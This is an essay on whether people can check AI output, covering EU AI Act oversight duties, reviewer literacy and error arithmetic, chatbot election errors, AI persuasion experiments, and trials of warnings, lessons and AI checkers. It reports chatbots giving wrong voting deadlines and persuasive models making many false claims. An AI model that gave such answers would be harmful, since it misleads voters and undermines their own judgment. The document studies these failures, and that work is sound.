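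The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff in AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union said stricter duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the difference, because the original article already required only measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy "to their best extent".

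Neither version deals with reading or arithmetic, so an employer could comply fully and still have a reviewer who can't work out a percentage.

### Reviewers at work and users at home

The woman with the notice has no legal duty to check anything. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reprints the first chapter of the Act, shows that people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from users' duties. Nobody has to train her or give her time to check, either. A chatbot's advice to double-check its answers is not human oversight, because nobody has made sure that she can.

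Many office workers fall between these two cases. An assistant who checks AI-written letters uses AI professionally, so her employer must support her AI literacy. But drafting letters is not usually a high-risk use, so the employer doesn't have to find a competent reviewer. Most checking at work is probably in this position.

### How well reviewers are likely to read

Job titles are a poor guide to reading skill, and education is only a rough one. The literacy levels in the table are OECD figures for 25-to-64-year-olds, except for the 36%, which is the earlier estimate. The last column is estimated from the success rates on the OECD's test and a rough guess at how people divide between the finer levels.

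| Highest education | Below Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 or higher | Expected success rate on a Level 3 reading task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below upper secondary | 61% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
| Upper secondary | 30% | 34% | 36% | 43% |
| Tertiary | 13% | 27% | 60% | 56% |

Clerks and care assistants often have an upper secondary education, while caseworkers and managers more often have a degree. If they read as well as other people with the same schooling, clerks and care assistants would get about 43% of Level 3 checks right, and caseworkers and managers about 56%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since people in office jobs read a lot and employers select them partly for their reading.

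Even so, if an employer picked ten graduates at random, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one was below Level 2. In Finland and Japan, over 80% of graduates reach Level 3, so requiring a degree would produce better reviewers there than in most countries.

The OECD notes that numeracy often differs more between occupations than literacy does. An overseer's occupation may therefore matter more for checking numbers than for checking text. For example, a loan officer and a care assistant may differ more in how well they check a calculation than in how well they check a summary.

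According to FE Week's *The latest OECD data isn't as positive as it's billed to be*, 8.5 million working-age adults in England have low literacy or numeracy, and they are "almost certainly" more likely to work in jobs such as administration, secretarial work and sales. The claim about jobs is plausible, but it is an inference from the national results. An employer that needs to know how well its reviewers read will have to test them on the kind of documents they review.

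### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer examines 60% of the cases and detects 47% of the errors in them, which is the expected success rate of all adults on a Level 3 reading task. The 50 errors and the 60% are invented. The number of errors that get through is

errors × (1 − share examined × share detected) = 50 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.47) ≈ 36.

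So the reviewer catches about 14 errors, or 28%. The table shows what happens if one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| The reviewer reads like the average graduate and detects 56% | 33 |
| The reviewer picks the right cases, so that the 60% contain 90% of the errors | 29 |
| A second reviewer examines the same cases | 28 |
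| The reviewer examines every case | 27 |
| A second reviewer independently picks and examines 60% of the cases | 26 |
| The reviewer detects every error in the cases examined | 20 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 18 |

The AI's error rate matters most here. Cutting it by a tenth prevents 3.6 errors from getting through, while increasing either the share of cases examined or the share of errors detected in those cases by a tenth prevents only 1.4. Increasing either share would matter more than cutting the error rate if the reviewer caught more than half of all errors. A benefits office often can't improve the system it has bought, but it can decide how many cases its staff have time to examine.

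The result for the second reviewer is optimistic because two people who read the same persuasive recommendation will tend to overlook the same errors. If they overlook exactly the same ones, 36 errors still get through. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved the case may also look less closely. The rule on biometric matches is therefore better than one that requires only two signatures, because it requires two separate confirmations.

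The calculation also leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer changes. As with ordinary users, changing about 2.5% of the correct cases he examines would cancel the benefit.

### Experiments with professionals

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that reviewers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. In recruitment, for example, the developer may have used a statistical measure of fairness, but EU courts have relied more on context and judgment than on statistics when deciding what is discrimination. A reviewer who follows the developer's measure can therefore still approve an unlawful decision.

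*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment that tested whether professionals prevent discrimination by an AI. In summer 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the person they chose had done many sums or repaid a lot.

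About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which type they had and warned the generic group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians.

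Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Reviewers who often override an AI can still let its bias through if they override the wrong recommendations.

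Poor reading is very unlikely to explain this result, as 94% of the professionals had a university education. The incentives may explain part of it. The professionals earned money for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance better (about 91–92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one). Some may have knowingly accepted the bias to earn more. Real employers can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews, the 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

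The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers such guidance, along with data on their performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether these measures would help.

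#### Medicine and public services

In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

Expertise more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but even the most experienced specialists misrated more than half of these images, although they could all read and had the evidence in front of them. A reviewer's general literacy is therefore probably more a minimum requirement for good oversight than a guarantee of it.

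In public services, officials may check least when the AI agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023, cited in Gaudeul and colleagues) found that officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This is often sensible, since two sources that agree are more likely to be right. But if the system was trained on past decisions by similar officials, it may repeat their mistakes, and its agreement is then little evidence that the decision is right.

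The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how an office can make review nearly useless. The tax authority used a risk model to select claims for investigation, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a risk factor. An official had to review each high-risk claim by hand but received no information about why the model had flagged it, so even a skilled reader could not check the model's reasoning. Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring that reviewers be able to interpret an output correctly.

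### Rare errors and attention

It is hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a tool among other objects in a picture. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If checking text works similarly, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI gets better and makes fewer of them.

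The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough, according to the article, for the operator to become complacent. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. One crash can't show how quickly attention fades, and a caseworker usually has more than a fraction of a second to respond. But a caseworker may approve hundreds of correct recommendations before encountering a wrong one, and will get no alert when that happens.

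A more accurate AI is usually still preferable, even if the reviewer catches fewer of its errors. If the system in the earlier calculation made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer caught none, 10 errors would get through instead of 36. Any improvement that removes more than 28% of the AI's errors leaves people better off, even if the reviewer then catches nothing, unless the remaining errors are much more serious.

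When errors are rare, a reviewer spends more time for each one he catches. If each case takes five minutes, examining 600 cases takes 50 hours. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, he spends about three and a half hours for each error he catches. With 10 errors, he spends almost 18 hours, even if he is just as attentive. An employer under pressure to save money will be tempted to give him less time per case.

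### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policies on these algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The rules then give agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the managers and developers who chose and built the system.

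Some practitioners have a similar worry. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

The experiments above largely support Green's claim that reviewers miss many errors. Green's other claim, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, is harder to establish because it requires knowing what the agencies would have done without the rules.

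The earlier calculation shows how large this effect would have to be to cancel the reviewer's benefit. Suppose an agency would accept at most 50 errors in 1,000 cases from a system without a reviewer. If the promise of a reviewer persuades it to accept 70, and the reviewer catches 28% of them, about 50 still get through and the public gains nothing from the review. If the agency would have used a system with 50 errors either way, the reviewer prevents 14 wrong decisions, some of which could have cost people their housing benefit.

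A better reviewer, who examines 90% of cases and detects 70% of the errors in them, catches 63% of errors overall, so about 18 of 50 get through. The benefit would then disappear only if the agency accepted a system with about 135 errors in 1,000 cases. To reach such rates, reviewers would probably need expertise in the subject, enough time for each case and the freedom to disagree with the system without being punished for slow work. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise helps, and pay and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But no experiment described here shows reviewers catching 63% of errors in an ordinary office.

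Oversight may also have value beyond catching errors. *Better together* notes that legal scholars often see its purpose as preserving human autonomy, in the sense of self-determination. A person who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to be heard by someone who can change the decision. This is a good argument for a caseworker who talks to her and reads her documents, but it does little to justify one who approves a recommendation in ten seconds.

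Green proposes that agencies, instead of simply removing the reviewer, first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the plan. The AI Act requires organisations to appoint competent reviewers, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require them to measure how many errors those reviewers catch.

The Parliament Magazine also argues for mandatory tests of human oversight. A benefits office could run one by secretly adding cases with known errors to its caseworkers' normal workload and removing them before anyone acts on them. With 100 of these cases, it could estimate the share of errors its caseworkers catch to within about ten percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, because caseworkers would catch a larger share of obvious mistakes than they do in their normal work.

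## Public skills and democratic oversight of AI

A benefits office that buys an AI system answers to elected politicians, and through them to voters such as the woman with the notice. Citizens may have to do three different things to keep some control over how others use AI.

Voters may have to judge political information that an AI gives them, such as a registration deadline or a summary of a candidate's record. They have to check it themselves, because usually nobody else sees the answer.

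People may also have to form a view on AI policy, such as whether benefits offices should use AI at all. This takes some idea of what AI does and what matters most, but people can reach a view without ever checking an output. Most Americans already have one. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said it is advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure.

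Finally, voters may have to hold governments and companies to account when an AI system does harm. Someone then has to check a large number of the system's outputs. Voters need not do this themselves, but they have to learn what the checks found and decide whom to blame.

### Skills, trust and a say in government

The Survey of Adult Skills also asked people about their social and political lives. The OECD compares adults with low foundational skills to adults with medium skills (Level 2 or 3 in both literacy and numeracy).

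| | Low skills | Medium skills |
|---|---|---|
| Feel that people like them have a say in what the government does (political efficacy) | 16% | 18% |
| Think that most people can be trusted | 25% | 35% |
| Volunteered in the past year | 23% | 33% |

The first two rows count people who answered 7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

The gap in political efficacy is small and varies by country. In 11 countries, adults with low skills are significantly less likely to feel they have a say, but in Israel and Poland they are more likely to. The OECD suggests two possible reasons for results like these. People with low skills may live under institutions that respond to them, or they may be less able to judge whether politics serves their interests. The data can't show which is right. The interviewer problems in Israel and Poland may also have put some capable people in the low-skill group. That would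 make the two groups look more alike but would not normally reverse the gap.

The gap in trust is clearer, though not universal. After adjusting for age, gender and migration background, the OECD finds a gap of 26 percentage points in Denmark but no significant gap in Japan, Korea, Poland or Slovakia. The pattern for volunteering also has exceptions, since Croatians with low skills volunteer more than those with medium skills.

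These results don't show that weak reading makes people distrustful or inactive, because the adjustments leave out income and schooling, and people with low skills may live in places where there is less trust. The survey measured trust in other people, which is different from trust in governments, companies or chatbots. In both groups, more than 80% of people did not report a strong sense of having a say, so a lack of skills is unlikely to be the main reason people feel powerless.

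### Election answers from chatbots

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how they used AI to prepare for the American midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used it or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites another survey, which found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. That survey's question seems to have been broader, which may explain part of the difference.

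Elections are only a small part of how people use AI for political matters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also counts conversations about taxes, courts and public services as political, a definition that includes the woman's question about her housing benefit. It finds that looking for information, writing and working with documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on election questions that people often type into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers were wrong or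 outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

McQue (2026) covered these results for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), says that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the findings. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

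Checking a deadline takes little reading. Finding it on an official website is much like the Recycling Guide question in the OECD's test, and about 67% of adults would succeed at a typical Level 2 task. But a wrong date looks as believable as the right one. If 12% of adults ask an AI how to vote and 5.9% of them get a misleading answer, about 7 in 1,000 adults are at risk. If 30% of those misled check and 67% of the checks succeed, between five and six of the seven still have the wrong information. Not all of them would lose their vote, but some elections are decided by smaller margins.

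When asked voting questions in Spanish, the services refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish. A voter who reads Spanish well and English poorly might therefore understand an answer but be unable to check it.

Other tests found more errors, partly because they required more complete answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated, though incomplete answers are not necessarily false. The Washington Post (Schaul and Duncan) asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48%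 of the time. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models that are now long out of date. About half of their answers were inaccurate, including one model's claim that Californians could vote by text message.

How much these errors matter depends on what voters would do without AI. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office, and that AI tools have become more accurate over the past year. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One specialist said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that many students could do the same with a search engine.

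Chatbots may also help people who find political texts hard to read. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare their options, and participants liked that it explained difficult terms. They generally felt they understood politics better afterwards, but people can feel better informed even after reading something false.

### Persuasion with many claims

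AI can also change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured participants' opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and used another AI model to check the models' claims.

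The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

This also reduced accuracy. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but instructions to use information lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them wrong.

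The false claims were probably a by-product, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Still, someone trying to check every claim would have little chance of keeping up. If such a conversation lasted nine minutes, the average in the experiments, a new claim would arrive about every 25 seconds, and six or seven of the claims would be false.

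A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models persuaded people better than champion debaters did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the other side had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

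Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes a single conversation months before an election less worrying than one in the final week, when the effect has little time to fade before the vote. Few people may want to discuss policy with a chatbot for so long outside a paid study.

These experiments provide little evidence about weak readers. Participants had to be fluent in English, and the 2025 experiments excluded people who failed a short writing test. Weak readers might be easier to persuade because they are less able to check claims, or harder to persuade because they take in fewer of them.

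### The argument that mixed skills weaken democratic control

The concern about adult skills and democracy can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Citizens control AI only if they can judge how governments and companies use it.
2. To judge this, they have to be able to check claims that come from AI or are about it.
3. Many adults can't do so reliably.
4. Citizens therefore don't control AI, and the people who build it or can check it decide for them.

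The evidence supports the third step well for difficult texts. Only about 47% of adults would succeed at a typical Level 3 reading task, and most people seldom check.

Voters can hold a government to account without understanding every technical decision. Few can judge how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices rise and can vote out a government over it. This works less well for AI when the harm is hard to see. If a system wrongly rejects 1 benefit claim in 50, each person affected sees only their own rejection and may think it is correct.

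Most replies concern the second step. Some people argue that individual mistakes may not matter in a large electorate. Others argue that citizens can leave the checking to someone else or learn what they need with help.

#### When errors cancel out

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group can be right even if its members are often wrong. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

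A group can choose well even when most of its members are guessing. Suppose the right choice in a referendum depends on one fact, which 47% of voters work out while the other 53% guess at random. Half of the guesses will be right, so 73.5% of voters choose correctly.

The guesses no longer cancel out if many voters ask the same chatbot and get the same wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who consulted a chatbot accepted 73% of its wrong answers. If voters did the same, and would otherwise have voted like everyone else, then

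share who vote correctly = 73.5% × (1 − 0.73 × share who ask the chatbot).

In AP-NORC's survey, 21% of respondents had used or planned to use AI on a candidate or ballot issue. If that share of voters ask, 62% still vote correctly. The majority becomes wrong once more than about 44% ask. But if only 5% of voters had worked out the fact and the rest had guessed, the majority would become wrong if 7% asked.

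Chatbots don't all give the same wrong answer, as the large differences between Claude and ChatGPT on voting questions show, but their errors are not independent. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with false information that AI seemed to have helped write. People on the same political side can also make similar errors, since people read data somewhat better when the result suits their side.

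Condorcet's result also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Much of AI policy is about what people want, such as how much privacy they would give up for faster benefit decisions, and weak readers are as much an authority on that as strong readers.

#### Leaving the checking to others

Citizens rely on other people to check bridges, medicines and company accounts, and they can do the same with AI. In the tests of election answers, for example, a small team checked thousands of answers, and a voter needs only to understand that one chatbot was wrong on a third of voting questions. Many adults at Level 1 could manage this, since it is one short sentence with a simple fraction.

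This reply answers much of the argument but has limits. The woman can't tell from an average error rate whether her own summary is wrong. Auditors can't check a system unless its owner gives them access, and official reviewers and professionals often miss errors too. Journalists are also under more strain as people read AI summaries instead of their articles, even though the chatbots depend on their work. In Gardner's data, local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of all citations and national outlets another 10.8%.

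Citizens also need good reason to trust the people who check AI. About eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to Labow, but 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Some of this distrust may be justified, but a voter who distrusts every regulator and newspaper has to either check everything personally or believe whichever source sounds best, which would probably hurt weak readers most.

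#### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lottery study an issue for several days and then make recommendations. Organisers usually set quotas so that the members resemble the population. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) gives an example with 30 to 36 graduates and 64 to 70 people without a degree.

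Members of a citizens' assembly get far more help than someone reading an AI answer at home. They receive learning materials, hear from experts and discuss the evidence with moderators, and *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) notes that they can ask for particular experts or sources. Much of this happens aloud, so a person who would struggle with a long report can ask someone who has read it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical assembly of 100 British citizens that would spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion.

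Members of the public have handled technical questions about AI sensibly. In 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days in Coventry and Manchester to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, the jurors generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. Their preferences depended on what people could do with an explanation, and they didn't have to check any AI outputs to form them.

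The following year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. The participants called for stronger laws, minimum standards and an independent body to oversee the technology.

Neither group seems to have tested its members' reading or tried to recruit people with low literacy. Quotas on education help only partly, because schooling is a rough guide to reading skill. If people with low skills agreed to join an assembly less often than others, by the same ratio as in the OECD's figures on volunteering (23% to 33%), an assembly of 100 without quotas would have about 24 members with low skills instead of 31. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can deal with AI policy, but weaker evidence that people who can barely read a page can do so.

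Assemblies also have limited power. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that their decisions are not always binding, although in Ireland a parliamentary committee formally reviews the recommendations. An assembly also has only about 100 members, so everyone else must still decide whether to trust it.

### Literacy tests for voting

Readers of research on how many citizens can't check a text might conclude that those citizens shouldn't vote. Some philosophers, including Jason Brennan in *Against Democracy* (2016), argue for giving more political power to people who know more. Governments have also used reading tests to keep people from voting, with very bad results.

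From 1890, Southern US states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Mississippi required voters to read a section of the state constitution, or to understand it when an official read it aloud. The officials chose the section and judged the answer, so they could pass a white man who couldn't read and fail a Black teacher. Louisiana exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, an exemption that left out nearly all Black men. The number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and banned them nationwide in 1970.

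The evidence on AI would not support even a fair test for voters, if anyone could design one. In the survey, no score separates people who can check a text from people who can't, because weak readers get some checks right and strong readers get some wrong. Excluding everyone with low foundational skills would take the vote from 37% of American adults, disproportionately older people and immigrants.

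Excluding poor readers from voting would do little to improve decisions. When voters guess independently, their votes mostly cancel out, so removing those voters gains almost nothing. Errors that many voters share do more damage, but good readers fall for them too, and correcting the chatbot or website that spreads an error helps everyone.

Weak readers also have interests that others may neglect. Brazil did not let illiterate citizens vote until 1985, and voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, which many spoiled by mistake. In the 1990s the country introduced voting machines with a number pad and photographs of the candidates. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that the machines raised the share of valid votes by more than ten percentage points, mainly among less educated people. State governments then spent more on health care, and fewer poor mothers had underweight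 babies.

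## Trials of ways to help people check

Brazil's voting machines helped weak readers vote without teaching anyone to read. AI companies could similarly make answers easier to check, while warnings, lessons and courses are meant to make users better at checking. Hardly any trials of these remedies tested people's reading or arithmetic, so we mostly have to infer how much they would help someone at Level 1.

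### Warnings and disclaimers

Kelley and colleagues showed respondents to their American survey draft messages about AI and asked them to highlight the words they liked or disliked. People preferred reminders to check the results. They did not like or see much use in general statements that AI makes mistakes, and they particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results. Some wanted to know how to check, or how often AI is wrong.

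The exercise did not measure whether any message made people check more, and the popular messages may not be the effective ones. People also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", which could easily make them check less. Still, their dislike of general warnings makes sense, because most already knew AI makes mistakes. An instruction to check at least tells people what to do, but someone at Level 1 may also need to know what to compare the answer with.

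Warnings can help to some extent. In a 2024 experiment led by Mahjabin Nahar, 419 people judged AI answers, some of which contained invented information. Those who saw a warning were better at spotting the invented information and trusted the genuine answers about as much as before. In another 2024 experiment, by Jessica Bo and colleagues, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures with advice from an AI. A disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance, but people generally did not get better at deciding when to follow the AI.

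A warning is probably more useful if it tells people where the AI is likely to fail. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a 2021 trial in which a short text explained that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. People who read it accepted significantly fewer wrong answers. If a chatbot warned that it sometimes calculates a percentage from the wrong starting amount, the woman with the benefit notice would know which figure to check.

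### Source links, highlights and displayed uncertainty

Links to sources seem to help when people are paying attention. In a 2025 experiment led by Sunnie Kim, 308 people answered questions with the help of an AI. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, but sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. In ordinary use, however, Google users open a cited source after only about 1% of AI summaries, so most would get little benefit from a link.

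A link also helps only with finding the source. A person at Level 1 who opens a 20-page insurance policy still has to find the right sentence. Showing that sentence next to the claim it supports would help more. The woman would then have to compare two sentences instead of a summary and a two-page notice.

If highlighting turned a Level 3 reading task into a Level 2 one, the expected success rate would rise from 47% to 67% for all adults, and from 19% to 45% for someone in the middle of Level 1. This is an estimate from test questions, not a trial result. It also assumes that the AI highlights the right sentence, since a reader who looks only at the highlighted sentence would miss an exception on the next page.

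AI systems can also show how uncertain they are. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to compare cars with the help of an AI and coloured its figures according to how confident the model was. People noticed many more of the wrong figures with the colours. In an experiment led by Kim (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with AI help. When the AI's answers began with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

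Colours probably suit weak readers better than probabilities, which many people misread. But Steyvers and colleagues' results on wording suggest that such signals are useful only if they match the AI's real chance of being right. If the model gives a wrong answer high confidence, the error is left uncoloured and may look safe.

### Short lessons

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short text about AI helps students reject ChatGPT's mistakes. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematics puzzles designed for younger pupils. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT, and half the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a short general introduction.

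| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The students who read the longer text rejected answers more readily but less selectively. They were 1.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, compared with 2.3 times for the other students. Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. Such a lesson would do more harm than good if the AI were mostly accurate.

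The trial was too small to show whether the text reduces over-reliance. Its results are compatible with anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 trial in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, but they note that earlier trials used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently.

Even if training taught people to doubt AI answers, they would still have to find the right answer, which is harder. The Estonian students rejected 69 wrong answers but solved only 22 of those puzzles correctly. They were about to finish upper secondary school, so few are likely to have had very weak skills. Adults at Level 1 would probably find the right answer less often.

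#### Looking up a source elsewhere

Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar website after a few seconds to see what others say about it, a method known as lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in this method in an American school district in 2022. Among the 499 students, those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online sources were credible than a comparison group from similar classes. The lessons were part of a compulsory course, so the students probably included some weak readers.

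Older adults may benefit too. Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock (2022) studied an online course that taught people over 60 to look up sources and trace images. The share of news items they judged correctly rose from 64% to 85%, while a comparison group hardly improved. But participants had chosen to take the course, so they may have been unusually motivated.

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false news stories, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable websites. Lessons therefore have to teach people how to choose between search results, which requires a lot of reading. With an AI answer, users must also decide which claim to look up, because the answer may not name a source.

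### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI can read far more than a person has time for, but whether its verdict helps depends on how people use it. In a 2024 experiment led by Matthew DeVerna, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

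#### The MIT Media Lab study

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, and afterwards judged new items alone.

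The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as people getting worse at detecting misinformation on their own.

That goes further than the evidence allows, because no group did the same tasks without AI, and people may have been tired or bored by the end of the last session. Their accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The study still gives good reason to doubt that using an AI checker teaches people to check for themselves, although 18 of the 67 participants became more convinced over the month that the AI was teaching them.

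People who were wrong at first changed their minds in 81% of conversations with the chatbot. These results also make the chatbot look better than it was, because Rani and colleagues had first removed the 6 of 55 items that it misjudged. With those items included, it would probably have persuaded some people to give up correct answers.

How the chatbot talks to people may matter. Participants it asked more guiding questions tended to do better on fakes afterwards, without its help. But the researchers compared many features of the conversations, so some of the correlations could easily have arisen by chance. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the choice of approach was "a trade-off between speed and effort". Many people use AI to save time and may not welcome a series of questions.

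#### Errors that two systems share

Using a second AI to check the first is least useful when both make the same mistake. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Suppose two AI systems each get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 25 of these are the same questions. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, the systems would give the same wrong answer to 15 of those 25, and the user would take this agreement as confirmation. The systems would disagree on 60 questions, including the other 35 that the first system got wrong. The user could check these 60 answers instead of all 1,000 and catch up to 70% of the first system's errors.

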